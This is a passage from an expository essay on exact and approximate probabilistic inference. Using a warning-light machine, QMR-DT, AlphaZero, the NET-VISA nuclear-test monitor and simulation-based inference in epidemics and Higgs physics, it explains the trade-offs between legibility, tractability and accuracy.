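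Another class of networks is easy because of its probabilities. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby proved that a random-sampling algorithm can efficiently approximate answers in networks without extreme conditional probabilities. Huggins states this condition in terms of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that each value of a variable can have across the states of the variable's causes. The largest such ratio must not grow too quickly with the size of the network. The hard examples break this condition because they depend on rules that hold with certainty.

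The condition is harder to meet than it looks. The warning light violates it because the light has probability 0 of being on when there are no faults, although a small leak probability would fix that. The problem is worse for a finding with a hundred strong causes in a medical network. If all hundred diseases were present, the probability that the finding is absent would be close to 0, so the ratio is enormous even though no single link is certain.

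Many joint states may also be too improbable to matter. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013), another older paper with a late online date, counts 2^576 combinations of diseases in its version of QMR-DT but argues that those with more than five or six diseases have negligible probability. Jaakkola and Jordan reply that the search method succeeded on cases with few diseases, which Quickscore could already solve, and that nobody can assume in advance that the probability drops sharply beyond a given number of diseases. They still support approximation. They acknowledge that exact and approximate inference are both NP-hard but warn against calling them "equally hard", since engineers routinely approximate the behaviour of solids and fluids whose equations they cannot solve exactly.

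### Is describing the world simpler than answering questions about it?

Bengio and colleagues make the stronger claim in their Scientist AI paper that "describing how the world works" is much simpler than describing "how to answer questions about it". They mainly hope that this would let a model need less data, since real observations would only have to identify the best theories. They point out that Wikipedia, and even the whole scientific literature, is small compared with the datasets used to train language models.

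"Simpler" can mean having a shorter description or taking less time to compute, and in their own example of Go, a program can be one without the other. A program that plays Go perfectly is hardly longer than the rules. It tries every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of the game, then picks a move that leads to the best result, but in practice it would never finish. Champion-level play needs a large neural network only because the program has to choose each move within seconds or minutes. A more exact claim would be that, for many short models, any *fast* way of answering questions takes up far more space than the model. This is plausible and enough for their argument about training data.

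Chess is a clear example of trading space for time. The rules fit on a page or two. Tables of perfect play for every position with at most seven pieces take up more than 16 terabytes, but looking up a move in them takes a fraction of a second.

Other models are long to describe but easy to query. A national railway timetable is long, but finding the next train from a given station is trivial, and almost all the effort goes into collecting the facts. Much of what people know about geography, history and medicine is similar, because no short theory would let anyone derive it. A system that needed this knowledge would have to get it from data one fact at a time, so the saving that Bengio and colleagues expect would be smaller. Some models are easy both to describe and to query, such as a thousand independent coin tosses, while QMR-DT has a long table and its queries also take a lot of computation.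 The amount of computation a query needs depends much more on how the variables interact than on the length of the model.

Bengio and colleagues also describe how the difficulty of inference could change the world model itself. To compare theories, Scientist AI has to calculate how probable each one makes the data, which usually requires marginalization as well. The neural network that answers users' questions might have to estimate this probability too. If a theory is very hard to compute with, the network is likely to underestimate how well it explains the data, and the system will trust the theory less than it should. Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it favours theories that are easier to compute with, as chemistry is compared with quantum physics. But it also means that an inference error can become a model error, and someone who reads the resulting theories could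 not tell that a better one was ranked lower because it needed too much computation.

### Making exact answers cheap

A designer who wants fast exact answers can restrict the model to a form that guarantees them. One way is knowledge compilation, which translates a model once, however much computation that takes, into a form in which later queries are fast. The chess tables are an extreme example of knowledge compilation.

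The machine with one light is small enough to compile by hand. Say that a fault "fires" if it is present and turns on the light. A fires with probability 0.08, B with 0.045 and C with 0.018. The light is on if A, B or C fires, but adding the three numbers gives 0.143, which is too high because it counts cases where two faults fire more than once. The remedy is to rewrite the rule as cases that cannot overlap:

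- A fires.
- A does not fire, and B does.
- Neither A nor B fires, and C does.

Probabilities of non-overlapping cases add up, and within each case the faults are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

P(light on) = 0.08 + 0.92 × (0.045 + 0.955 × 0.018) ≈ 0.137

This formula is a small circuit, with numbers entering at one end and passing through two multiplications and two additions. It can answer other questions with a change to its inputs. The 0.92 for "A does not fire" consists of 0.90 for machines without fault A and 0.02 for machines where A is present but the light ignores it. To find the probability that A is present and the light is on, keep only the 0.02:

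P(A and light on) = 0.08 + 0.02 × (0.045 + 0.955 × 0.018) ≈ 0.0812

Dividing by 0.1372 gives 0.592 again. For 600 faults, the circuit would need 599 multiplications and 599 additions.

A probabilistic circuit is a network of weighted additions and multiplications like this one that represents a whole probability distribution. Exact marginalization is fast if the terms the circuit multiplies together share no variables and the terms it adds together all cover the same variables. (Specialists call the first condition decomposability, which is unrelated to Lipton's use of the word.) To sum over a variable that a query leaves out, the program sets that variable's inputs to 1 and runs through the circuit once, which takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

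A compiled circuit can be very large. When several lights are on, the cases that keep one light's faults from overlapping must be subdivided by the cases for the other lights, so the number of cases can grow very quickly. If a compiler could always produce a small circuit, counting solutions would be easy, and Roth's result makes that very unlikely. Compilation is worthwhile when the circuit is small enough to work with and will be used for many queries.

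A large circuit is also much harder to read than the model it came from. In the small circuit above, the bracket is about 0.062, the probability that B or C fires. Every intermediate number in a compiled circuit has an exact meaning like this, but a circuit might have millions of them, and nobody would name them. This need not matter if the original model is kept, because people can read its graph while a program uses the circuit. Compilation follows fixed rules, so an engineer can check that the two agree.

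That option isn't available if a program learns the circuit directly from data, because there is no readable original. Learned circuits have also been less successful than neural networks with images and text, though they are getting larger. Honghua Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a sparser arrangement of the weights let them train larger circuits. They also reported the best results so far, among models that allow exact inference, on the ImageNet picture collection and a text collection of about a billion words. Both collections are much smaller than the data used to train current language models.

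Another option is to simplify the assumptions. If the technician assumes that the machine has exactly one fault, there are only three possibilities to compare, however many lights are on. With the first light on, the probability of A is 0.57 instead of 0.59, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the technician then finds fault B, the single-fault assumption makes A impossible, whereas the original model gives it a probability of 0.11. Both computations are exact. The restricted model removes the risk of inference error by accepting more model error, which someone told only that the answers are exact could miss.

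### Legibility, tractability and accuracy

These examples show a trade-off between legibility, or how easily people can read a model's parts and rules, and tractability, or how little computation it takes to get exact answers from it. A short, readable model often takes a lot of computation to query, and rewriting it to need less, while keeping its predictions the same, often makes it long and hard to read. A designer can avoid this choice by changing the predictions, as the single-fault assumption does. The trade-off has many exceptions, such as the row of 1,000 machines.

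| Type of model | Legibility | Cost of a query | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable graph, such as QMR-DT | High for each link, though nobody can work through a hard case by hand | Can double with each positive finding | Depends on the knowledge that experts put in |
| Circuit compiled from a graph | Low, but people can still read the graph | Proportional to the circuit's size, which can be enormous | Same as the graph |
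| Circuit learned from data | Low | Proportional to the circuit's size | So far usually below neural networks on images and text |
| Graph limited to a single fault | High | One term per fault | Poor when faults occur together |
| Neural network trained to answer questions | Low | One run of the network, for an approximate answer | Often high on familiar kinds of data, without a guarantee |

This trade-off is different from the better-known one between accuracy and interpretability, the idea that a model simple enough to understand must predict less well. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed that idea in a 2019 article urging people to stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized variables, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In her best-known example, a list of three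 rules about age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. She reasoned that if many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them.

Even if Rudin is right about accuracy, querying QMR-DT takes just as much computation. Her rule list uses a person's age, sex and record, and gives a prediction after at most three checks. It is used for a single question, and every input is available. A world model has to handle questions that its author did not anticipate, with most of the variables missing, and the missing variables make the computation slow. A readable rule list trained to diagnose one disease from a fixed set of tests might do well, but it would have no rule for finding how probable the disease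 is in a patient who skipped two of the tests and already has another illness.

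## Approximate inference by search, sampling and trained networks

When a model has too many combinations to add up, a program can look at some of them and estimate the rest, or replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. The warning-light machine doesn't need these methods, because we can easily calculate that fault A has a probability of 0.592 when the light is on. Knowing this answer makes the machine a good example for testing them.

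### Drawing cases from the model

Rejection sampling is the simplest method. The program runs the simulator many times, discards every run in which the light stayed off, and counts how many of the remaining runs include fault A. Of 1,000 runs, about 137 remain. If n runs remain and the true probability is p, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.592 × 0.408 / 137) ≈ 0.04

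About two in three estimates will therefore fall between 0.55 and 0.63. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Readers can judge how much to trust the estimate by the number of runs that remain.

When the evidence is improbable, the program has to discard most of its runs. If the model gives the evidence a probability of 10^-9, the program needs about a billion runs for each one it can keep. Ordinary evidence can be this improbable. Any particular set of results from thirty independent yes-or-no tests, each equally likely to come out either way, has a probability of about one in a billion.

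Importance sampling wastes fewer runs. The program draws hypotheses from a distribution q that the designer chooses, called the proposal, and corrects for this choice by giving each draw a weight:

w = P(h) × P(d | h) / q(h)

The estimate for fault A is the total weight of the draws that include A, divided by the total weight of all the draws. If the program tosses a fair coin for each fault, it draws "all three faults" as often as "only A", but the first has a weight of about 0.0008 and the second about 0.6. With 1,000 such draws, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.026.

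A poor proposal can ruin the estimate. Coin tosses would be useless for QMR-DT, the network of 600 diseases, because almost every draw would have about 300 diseases at once and a handful of draws would carry nearly all the weight. An engineer could see that failure in the weights. But suppose the proposal for the machine includes fault C only once in 10,000 draws. Nine times in ten, a run of 1,000 draws will not contain C. The program then reports a probability of about 0.67 for A and zero for C, when the right answer for C is 0.13. The weights all look normal, because the missing draws are the ones that would have had enormous weights.

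### Walking from one explanation to another

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, starts from one hypothesis and repeatedly tries small changes to it. In the simplest version, where each change is as likely to be tried as its reverse, the program moves from hypothesis h to a changed hypothesis h′ with probability

min(1, P(h′) P(d | h′) / [P(h) P(d | h)])

and otherwise stays where it is. The overall probability of the data, P(d), would appear above and below the line and cancels, so the program never has to compute the sum over all hypotheses. In the long run, the share of steps it spends at each hypothesis equals that hypothesis's posterior probability.

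The program may need many steps to reach the right probabilities. Suppose it adds or removes one fault at a time and has reached "only A". It always rejects removing A, because that would leave nothing to explain the light. To get to "only B", it has to pass through "A and B", which is about 6% as probable as "only A". On average it stays at "only A" for about 34 steps. If all three faults were a hundred times rarer, it would stay for about 3,500. In that case, three in four runs of 1,000 steps that started at "only A" would never leave it, and the program would report that A is certain, when the right answer is 0.56.

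Statisticians call the separate peaks of a probability distribution modes, and MCMC typically errs by failing to move between them. Starting several runs from different hypotheses can expose this problem if the starting points are near different modes. In the machine example, a designer could also add a move that swaps one fault for another. This requires knowing something about which explanations compete, so good MCMC programs often contain a lot of knowledge about their subject.

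*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) addresses a similar problem in a program that infers earthquakes and explosions from recordings of ground motion. Its model describes each arriving wave by its arrival time, a few numbers for its overall shape and 220 more for the fine detail. If the program shifts the arrival time slightly, the old 220 numbers may no longer fit the recording, so the program tends to reject the shift even when the new time is better. Moore and Russell chose assumptions that let the program sum over the 220 numbers exactly, and used MCMC only for the rest.

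Particle filters are for evidence that arrives over time, such as sensor readings from a moving robot. The program keeps a fixed number of guesses about the current hidden state, called particles. For each new observation it runs the model forward one step from every particle, and then updates the particle's weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(observation | state of the particle)

It then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. The computation for each update is proportional to the number of particles and does not grow with the length of the history.

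Copying reduces variety, and the filter cannot copy a state that no particle has reached. Suppose a fault begins in any given hour with probability 1 in 100,000. In a filter with 1,000 particles, the chance that the fault begins in at least one of them is about 1% per hour. When the real machine develops the fault, about four days will pass on average before any particle includes it. More particles help, but the number required can grow exponentially with the number of hidden quantities in the model.

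### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference turns the problem into optimization. The designer picks a family of distributions that are easy to compute with, and the program looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior. It does this by raising the right-hand side of an inequality that holds for every q:

log P(d) ≥ Σ q(h) log [P(h) P(d | h) / q(h)]

The gap between the two sides is Σ q(h) log [q(h) / P(h | d)], known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, so narrowing the gap brings q closer to the posterior. The method is often much faster than sampling, but unlike sampling error, its remaining error does not shrink with more computation once the program has found the best member of the family.

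The errors also tend toward overconfidence. A common choice is to treat all the latent variables as independent. For the lit machine, the hypothesis "no faults" is impossible, and the divergence is infinite if q gives it any probability. Independent faults can rule out "no faults" only if one of them is certain. The best q therefore gives A probability 1, B 0.06 and C 0.02, while the correct probabilities are 0.59, 0.33 and 0.13. In general, the overconfidence arises because minimizing this divergence penalizes q heavily for giving probability to hypotheses that the evidence rules out and only lightly for leaving out ones that it supports.

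Swapping q and the posterior in the divergence reverses the bias. The best independent q now gives the correct probability for each of the three faults (0.59, 0.33 and 0.13), but it gives a probability of 0.24 to "no faults". Minimizing the swapped divergence directly requires averages over the posterior, which the program was meant to compute.

Designers can also limit the approximation to part of the problem. For QMR-DT, Jaakkola and Jordan treated some of a patient's positive findings exactly and replaced each of the others with a bound that splits into one factor per disease. Each finding treated exactly doubles the computation, so the user can trade speed for accuracy by choosing how many to treat this way.

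### Training a network in advance

All these methods start again for every query. Amortized inference does most of the computation once, by training a neural network that can answer many queries quickly. To generate training data, a program draws a hypothesis h from the prior and runs the model forward to get matching evidence d. It then gives the evidence to the network and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty −log q(h | d), where q is the network's estimated probability. Among simulated cases with the light on, 59% include fault A, so the average penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.59 for fault A, and training doesn't require correct posteriors as examples.

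This training minimizes the divergence in its swapped direction, averaged over the simulated evidence, so the network tends to spread its probability too widely rather than too narrowly. Training needs only runs of the model, so it also works for simulators whose likelihood cannot be computed, which the next section covers. Once trained, the network gives an answer in one pass.

A trained network can still be badly wrong. If evidence has a probability of 10^-9, then 16 million simulated cases will almost certainly include no example of it, and the network will have to extrapolate but will still return a probability. The form of its output can also hide modes. If a radio bearing fits two harbours 100 km apart, a network that can only return one bell curve will centre it in the open sea between them. Even a more flexible network may miss a mode that holds 1% of the probability, because getting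 it wrong adds little to the average penalty, and that mode may be the dangerous case the user wanted to know about.

One remedy is to use the network to propose hypotheses and the world model to check them. *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2017) does this for models written as programs that make random choices. At each random choice, the network takes the evidence and the earlier choices as input and outputs a proposal distribution for the current one. The importance weight of a complete run is the likelihood of the evidence, multiplied by each choice's probability under the model and divided by each choice's probability under the network's proposal.

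Suppose the machine can have only one fault, the correct probability of A is 0.57, and a badly trained network proposes A in 80% of runs and B and C in 10% each. Each draw of B then gets about 4.3 times the weight of a draw of A, and each draw of C about 1.7 times. After 1,000 draws, the estimate for A is close to 0.57. A bad network wastes draws, but with enough of them the estimate still converges on the answer the readable model implies. If the network never proposed C, however, the weights could not correct the estimate, because they apply only to faults that are drawn, as in the earlier example of importance sampling.

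Le and colleagues tested the method on Captchas. Their model was a short program that picks letters, fonts and positions, then renders and distorts an image. After training on about 16 million simulated images, the system could read a new Captcha in less than a tenth of a second, whereas their version of an earlier MCMC method took minutes. On images generated by the model, it read between 91% and 99.9% correctly, depending on the style.

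At first, the network read fewer than 10% of real images from Wikipedia and Facebook, mostly because it had learned to invert a program whose fonts and noise did not match the real ones. Importance weights could not fix this, because they correct an answer only towards what the model implies. Le and colleagues adjusted the model's priors for font size and noise over several rounds, and accuracy rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook. They concluded that a model that is too broad is better than one that is narrow and wrong. Because the priors were explicit numbers in a program, the researchers could change them without designing a new network.

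### GFlowNets

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), by Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues, introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which don't need the simulator to produce the evidence by chance. A GFlowNet builds a hypothesis in steps, for example by starting with no faults, adding one at a time and then stopping. It is trained to finish at each hypothesis h with probability proportional to a score R(h), called the reward. To make it sample from a posterior, the designer sets R(h) to P(h) × P(d | h), which a program can compute for any one hypothesis without summing over all hypotheses.

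Malkin, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory Balance*, gave a condition that every path τ to a hypothesis h should satisfy:

Z × P_F(τ) = R(h) × P_B(τ | h)

P_F(τ) is the probability that the network takes this path, the product of the probabilities of its steps. P_B(τ | h) is the probability of taking the same path backwards when dismantling h one step at a time. Z is a single number that the system learns along with the network. The training loss for a path is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

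If the loss is zero for every possible path, the network samples from the exact posterior. Adding up the condition over all the paths that lead to h gives Z × P(network finishes at h) = R(h), because the backward probabilities sum to 1. Adding this up over all hypotheses shows that Z equals the sum of the rewards. For the lit machine, Z would be 0.137, the probability that the light is on. The hypothesis "A and B" has a reward of 0.0048, and the network can add the two faults in either order. If the backward probabilities are equal, the network should take each of the two paths with probability 0.0024 / 0.137, or about 0.0175.

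Training only measures the loss on paths that the program tries. Suppose a network never adds fault C, sets Z to 0.119 and gives A a probability of 0.67. Its loss is zero on every path without C, so if all the training paths come from the network itself, training will not reveal the mistake. Designers therefore mix in random steps, or start from a hypothesis that they know is good and work backwards. QMR-DT has 2^600 combinations, so no training run could try more than a tiny fraction of the paths, and a low average loss is some evidence of good inference but far from proof. Bengio and his colleagues propose GFlowNets as one way to train the inference network in Scientist AI, so errors on untried paths could go undetected there too.

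In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a network called TabPFN on about 130 million artificial tables generated from random causal models. Given a real table it had never seen, the network predicted the missing labels in one pass. On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest competing methods did after four hours of tuning. A version released later that year handled 50,000 rows. These results suggest that trained inference can scale to a prior over very many causal models, and that such a prior can be broad enough for real data. But TabPFN returns only predictions, so users can't inspect the causal model they rest on.

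*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a loss derived from trajectory balance to train language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model scored about ten percentage points higher on mathematics problems than the same model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. This shows that the loss works on networks of a useful size, though well below the largest. The result is weaker evidence that the models learned accurate inference, because the reward was for correct answers and the benchmarks measured accuracy, so a model could score well without sampling its solutions in the right proportions.

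### AlphaZero: exact rules, search and a learned evaluation

A game planner faces a similar problem, but it has to search through future moves instead of hidden causes. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaZero, which combines the exact rules of the game with a tree search and a neural network. For any position, the network estimates who will win and how likely each legal move is to be worth considering.

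The search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows promising moves. At each position, it chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through this move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this move there, and c sets how much it explores. The search tries moves with a high P early, but if a move leads to poor results, its low Q makes the search try it less often. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that evaluation to update Q for every move that led there. After hundreds of these passes, AlphaZero plays a move that the search tried often.

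It learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and the eventual winner. This is amortized inference, because the network gradually learns from the search to produce immediately what previously required one. The improved network then makes the next search better.

Both the network and the search contribute to playing strength. Guided by its network, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. It won 155 games out of 1,000 against Stockfish and lost 6. DeepMind also tested AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, without the search. The full system had an Elo rating of 5,185 at Go, and the network alone had 3,055. A gap that large means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system, although it was still roughly as strong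 as the program that beat the European champion in 2015.

The rules supply the legal moves and the exact result of a finished game, and anyone can check a line of play against them. DeepMind's later system MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without using the rules to look ahead. It searches with a model it learned, in which positions are lists of numbers that a person cannot set up on a board.

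Large inference errors can remain even when the rules are perfect and the search is strong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a leading open-source program of similar design. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones that it then failed to defend. Human amateurs could learn the strategy. The network evaluated these positions incorrectly, and the search was too shallow to correct the errors. Self-play had probably produced few such positions, just as simulated training cases contain few examples of rare evidence.

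### NET-VISA: monitoring for nuclear tests

NET-VISA, which is in use, applies approximate inference to a readable model of the real world. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, but a preparatory organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring system. At the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of a planned 321 stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Software turns the ground motion recorded at each seismic station into a list of "arrivals", moments when the signal rises above the background, each with a time, direction and amplitude. A second program has to group the arrivals that came from the same event and estimate where and when that event happened.

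There are many thousands of arrivals a day, and as many as 90% are false. The established program, Global Association (GA), groups arrivals with hand-written rules. According to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), GA missed nearly a third of the events in the magnitude range of interest, and about half of the events it reported were spurious, so a team of analysts corrected its lists. *NET-VISA* replaced the rules with a probabilistic model of how events produce arrivals.

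People can read the model part by part and dispute any number they think is wrong. Events of magnitude 2 or more occur at random, averaging 4.6 an hour, and each additional unit of magnitude makes an event ten times rarer. With probability 0.999 an event's location follows the pattern of past events, and with probability 0.001 it could be anywhere on Earth, which allows for an explosion in a place with no earthquakes. At 4.6 events an hour, the 0.001 probability amounts to about 40 events a year spread evenly over the globe.

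For each station and each of 14 types of seismic wave, a formula gives the probability that the station detects the wave, based on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. The arrival time is the event time plus a travel time from standard seismological tables, plus a random error that is occasionally large. Each station also has its own rate of false arrivals, and a strong arrival can set off further ones. Most of the parameters come from two and a half months of the analysts' lists.

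A station that records nothing also provides evidence. If the model gives a station a 95% chance of detecting a proposed event but the station recorded nothing, the proposal's probability falls by a factor of 20. Traditional methods located an event using only the stations that had detected it.

The inference algorithm searches for the single most probable set of events instead of computing the full posterior. It works through the data in overlapping 30-minute windows, improving one explanation step by step. It begins by treating every arrival as noise or as the tail of an earlier arrival.

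1. To propose new events, it works backwards from individual arrivals. An arrival's direction and angle suggest roughly where its source was, and the program tries locations around that point.
2. It reassigns each arrival to the event and wave type that explain it best, or back to noise if that is more probable.
3. It tries 100 random adjustments to each event's place, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best.
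4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, it deletes any event that makes the explanation less probable than treating its arrivals as noise.

Each event's score is the probability of the explanation with the event divided by its probability without it. The score does not depend on the other events, so the program can test a change without recomputing everything else. Arora and colleagues also tried simple MCMC methods and found that this search was faster and more accurate. But the program returns only one answer and gives no probabilities for the alternatives.

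They compared both programs with the analysts' list for a week they had left out of training. NET-VISA found 88.5% of the 832 events and GA found 69.7%, so NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events without adding false ones. The advantage was largest where evidence was scarce. Among the 36 events between magnitude 2 and 3, NET-VISA found 89% and GA found half. Part of the difference may come from GA's rules, which don't let data from the network's auxiliary stations start a new event.

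The CTBTO's data centre ran its own three-month test with a different standard for a match. Of 7,898 events that the analysts had confirmed, GA missed 1,977 and NET-VISA missed 1,084, or 45% fewer. This was a smaller reduction than in the developers' test. About half of the events NET-VISA reported matched nothing on the analysts' list, and GA's share was similar. Some of these might have been real, because analysts also miss events. In the continental United States, where a denser network provides a better record, the analysts' list included 3% of 132 known events and NET-VISA found 14%.

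Some of NET-VISA's errors come from particular assumptions. The model treats all depths down to 700 km as equally likely, and it found fewer events than GA between 400 and 600 km, though there were only 27 to find. It also treats events as independent, which is false for aftershocks. After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, aftershocks near the epicentre were five times as frequent as events normally are worldwide. NET-VISA still did well on that day's data, with 862 of its 876 events matching the analysts' list, compared with 747 of 1,208 for GA. Most of the aftershocks were probably large enough for many stations to detect clearly. But NET-VISA needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up with the data, whereas six are enough on a normal day.

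Because the model scores every explanation, engineers can sometimes tell whether the model or the search caused a disagreement. NET-VISA placed one event north of New Zealand about two degrees from the analysts' location. Its location scored higher under the model than theirs did, so a longer search would not have moved it closer to theirs. The analysts had also added an arrival by hand that the program did not have.

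Moore and Russell built a successor, SIGVISA, that models the recorded waves instead of a list of arrivals. It sums over 220 numbers per wave and uses a form of MCMC that can add and remove events. On data from the western United States, it found three times as many events as earlier systems and cut the average location error to a quarter of theirs. Waves from nearby events have similar shapes, so SIGVISA can detect an event from a faint signal at one station if its data include an earlier event in the same place.

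NET-VISA has moved into operation gradually. Since January 2018, analysts at the data centre have used it alongside GA to look for events that GA missed, and their lists grew by 4.6%, about seven events a day, in the following years. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports that the data centre was still testing a version for wider operational use in 2023. By September 2025 the centre was adding NET-VISA's events to its automatic event lists, according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025). The software now covers signals in air and water as well as rock. Shashkin and colleagues are working on priors estimated from five to ten years of data, so that the model's description of each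 station changes less from one period to the next.

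## Simulators and the faster models that stand in for them

NET-VISA can compare two explanations of the same seismic arrivals because its model includes a formula for how probable each explanation makes the data. Many simulators have no usable formula of this kind. They produce outcomes with the right frequencies, but nobody can calculate how probable a particular outcome is.

### An epidemic in one house

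Four people share a house, and one of them comes home with an infection. In each round, every infectious person has probability p of infecting each housemate who has not yet caught it, and then recovers and becomes immune. The newly infected people do the same in the next round, and the epidemic ends when a round produces no new infections. Running this model forward takes a few random numbers per round.

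Suppose all four people caught the infection and a doctor wants to infer p. Bayes' rule requires the likelihood, which here is the probability that everyone catches the infection for a given p. The doctor knows the final count but not the order of events, so she has to add up every hidden path that ends with four cases. Writing q for 1 − p:

| New infections in each round | Probability | Value if p = 0.3 |
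|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 0.027 |
| 2, then 1 | 3p²q(1 − q²) | 0.096 |
| 1, then 2 | 3p³q² | 0.040 |
| 1, then 1, then 1 | 6p³q³ | 0.056 |

The likelihood is 0.219 if p is 0.3 and 0.594 if p is 0.5, so the outcome is 2.7 times as likely at the higher value.

A larger outbreak has far more paths, since 100 further infections can be divided into rounds in 2^99 ways. If everyone in a village mixes equally, a program can avoid listing every path by keeping a table of how many people are infectious and how many are still susceptible. That shortcut fails once it matters who meets whom. If 500 villagers have their own households, schools and workplaces, the table has to track whether each villager is susceptible, infectious or immune, which takes more than 10^238 entries. A laptop can still run the simulator forward in a fraction of a second, because each run follows only one path.

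Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, write the general problem as

p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz

Here x is the data, θ are the parameters, such as how contagious a disease is, and z are the latent variables, which describe everything that happens inside the simulator as it produces x. A particle detector simulator can have billions of latent variables. The integral covers all their possible values, so the likelihood is intractable even though every line of the program is readable.

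### Inferring causes from simulations alone

Approximate Bayesian computation, or ABC, replaces the likelihood with a comparison between simulated and real data:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value.
3. Keep the value if the simulated data are within a distance ε of the real data.
4. Repeat many times, and treat the values kept as draws from the posterior.

This is rejection sampling with a looser test. An exact match is common in the house, but a simulation will almost never exactly match 60 daily case counts from the village, so the test needs a tolerance, ε. A large ε keeps values of θ that fit badly, and if ε is so large that every run passes, the method returns the prior.

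Users can get closer matches by comparing a few summaries, such as the total number of cases and the date of the peak, instead of all 60 counts. The choice of summaries then limits how accurate the answer can be. For example, the total alone cannot distinguish a very contagious disease with a short infectious period from a less contagious one with a long period, however many simulations the program runs. The number of simulations needed can also grow exponentially with the number of quantities compared, and users have to start again when they have new data.

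Neural networks remove the need for a tolerance. *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (2016) proposed training a network on simulated pairs of θ and x to output the posterior directly, a form of amortized inference. Cranmer and colleagues compare this with training a network to estimate the likelihood, or the ratio of the likelihoods of two parameter values. A network that outputs the posterior has the prior built in, so changing the prior later is awkward. The other two kinds work with any prior but need a further step, such as MCMC, to produce a posterior.

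The ratio is often the easiest to learn, because a network can get it by sorting simulations into two groups. If we simulate equal numbers of houses with p = 0.5 and p = 0.3, we can train a network to estimate, from the final count, the probability that a house came from p = 0.5. That value produces 73% of the houses where everyone caught the infection, so the network's best output for those houses is 0.73. Dividing 0.73 by 0.27 gives 2.7, the same ratio as the sum over paths. The network doesn't need to list the paths, because the simulator has already drawn them in the right proportions.

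All three kinds of network estimate θ but not the path. An epidemiologist who wants to know who infected whom needs a method that controls the simulator's random choices, such as the inference compilation that Le and colleagues used for Captchas. Cranmer and colleagues consider this control an advantage for interpretability because it yields a complete account of what may have happened.

### The width of the Higgs boson

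Physicists at CERN have used likelihood ratios from neural networks to study the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012. The boson decays so quickly that its mass is slightly blurred. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicts a blur, or width, of 4.1 MeV. Detectors can resolve masses only to about 1,500 to 3,000 MeV, so physicists infer the width by comparing two rates. The width affects how often Higgs bosons appear near their usual mass, but not how often they appear far above it ("off-shell").

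The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production*, looked for off-shell bosons in collisions that produced four electrons or muons. Other processes produce the same particles and interfere with the Higgs contribution, mostly destructively, so no single measured quantity separates the hypotheses well at every signal strength. An earlier analysis sorted the collisions into a histogram and treated all those in a bin alike. The new one used neural networks trained on simulated collisions to estimate a likelihood ratio for each collision.

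Both analyses used the same data and the same selection of collisions. The expected significance, which is how strongly the data should rule out a world without off-shell Higgs bosons if the Standard Model is right, rose from 0.5 standard deviations with the old method to 1.3 with the new one. If significance grew with the square root of the amount of data, as it does in simple cases, the old method would have needed almost seven times as much data to match the new one. The observed significance was 2.5, partly by chance. Combining this result with a second decay channel raised the significance to 3.7 and gave a width of 4.3 MeV, with a likely range of 2.4 to 7.0. The width estimate assumes that no unknown particles change the two rates differently, which better inference can't test.

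Gravitational-wave astronomers have an easier problem, because they can compute the likelihood. In *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2024) trained a network to infer 17 properties of two merging neutron stars in about a second. The fastest previous full analysis took two hours. The 17 numbers determine the signal, and the model assumes a simple distribution for the detector noise, so the program can compute the likelihood and use it to correct the network's draws with importance weights. In four sets of tests, every 100 weighted draws were worth between 31 and 49 draws from the exact posterior. Users can also tell from a low figure that the network has done badly. In an analysis like the one at CERN, there is no exact likelihood for computing the weights. Researchers have to check the networks on simulated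 data instead, partly because such networks can be overconfident.

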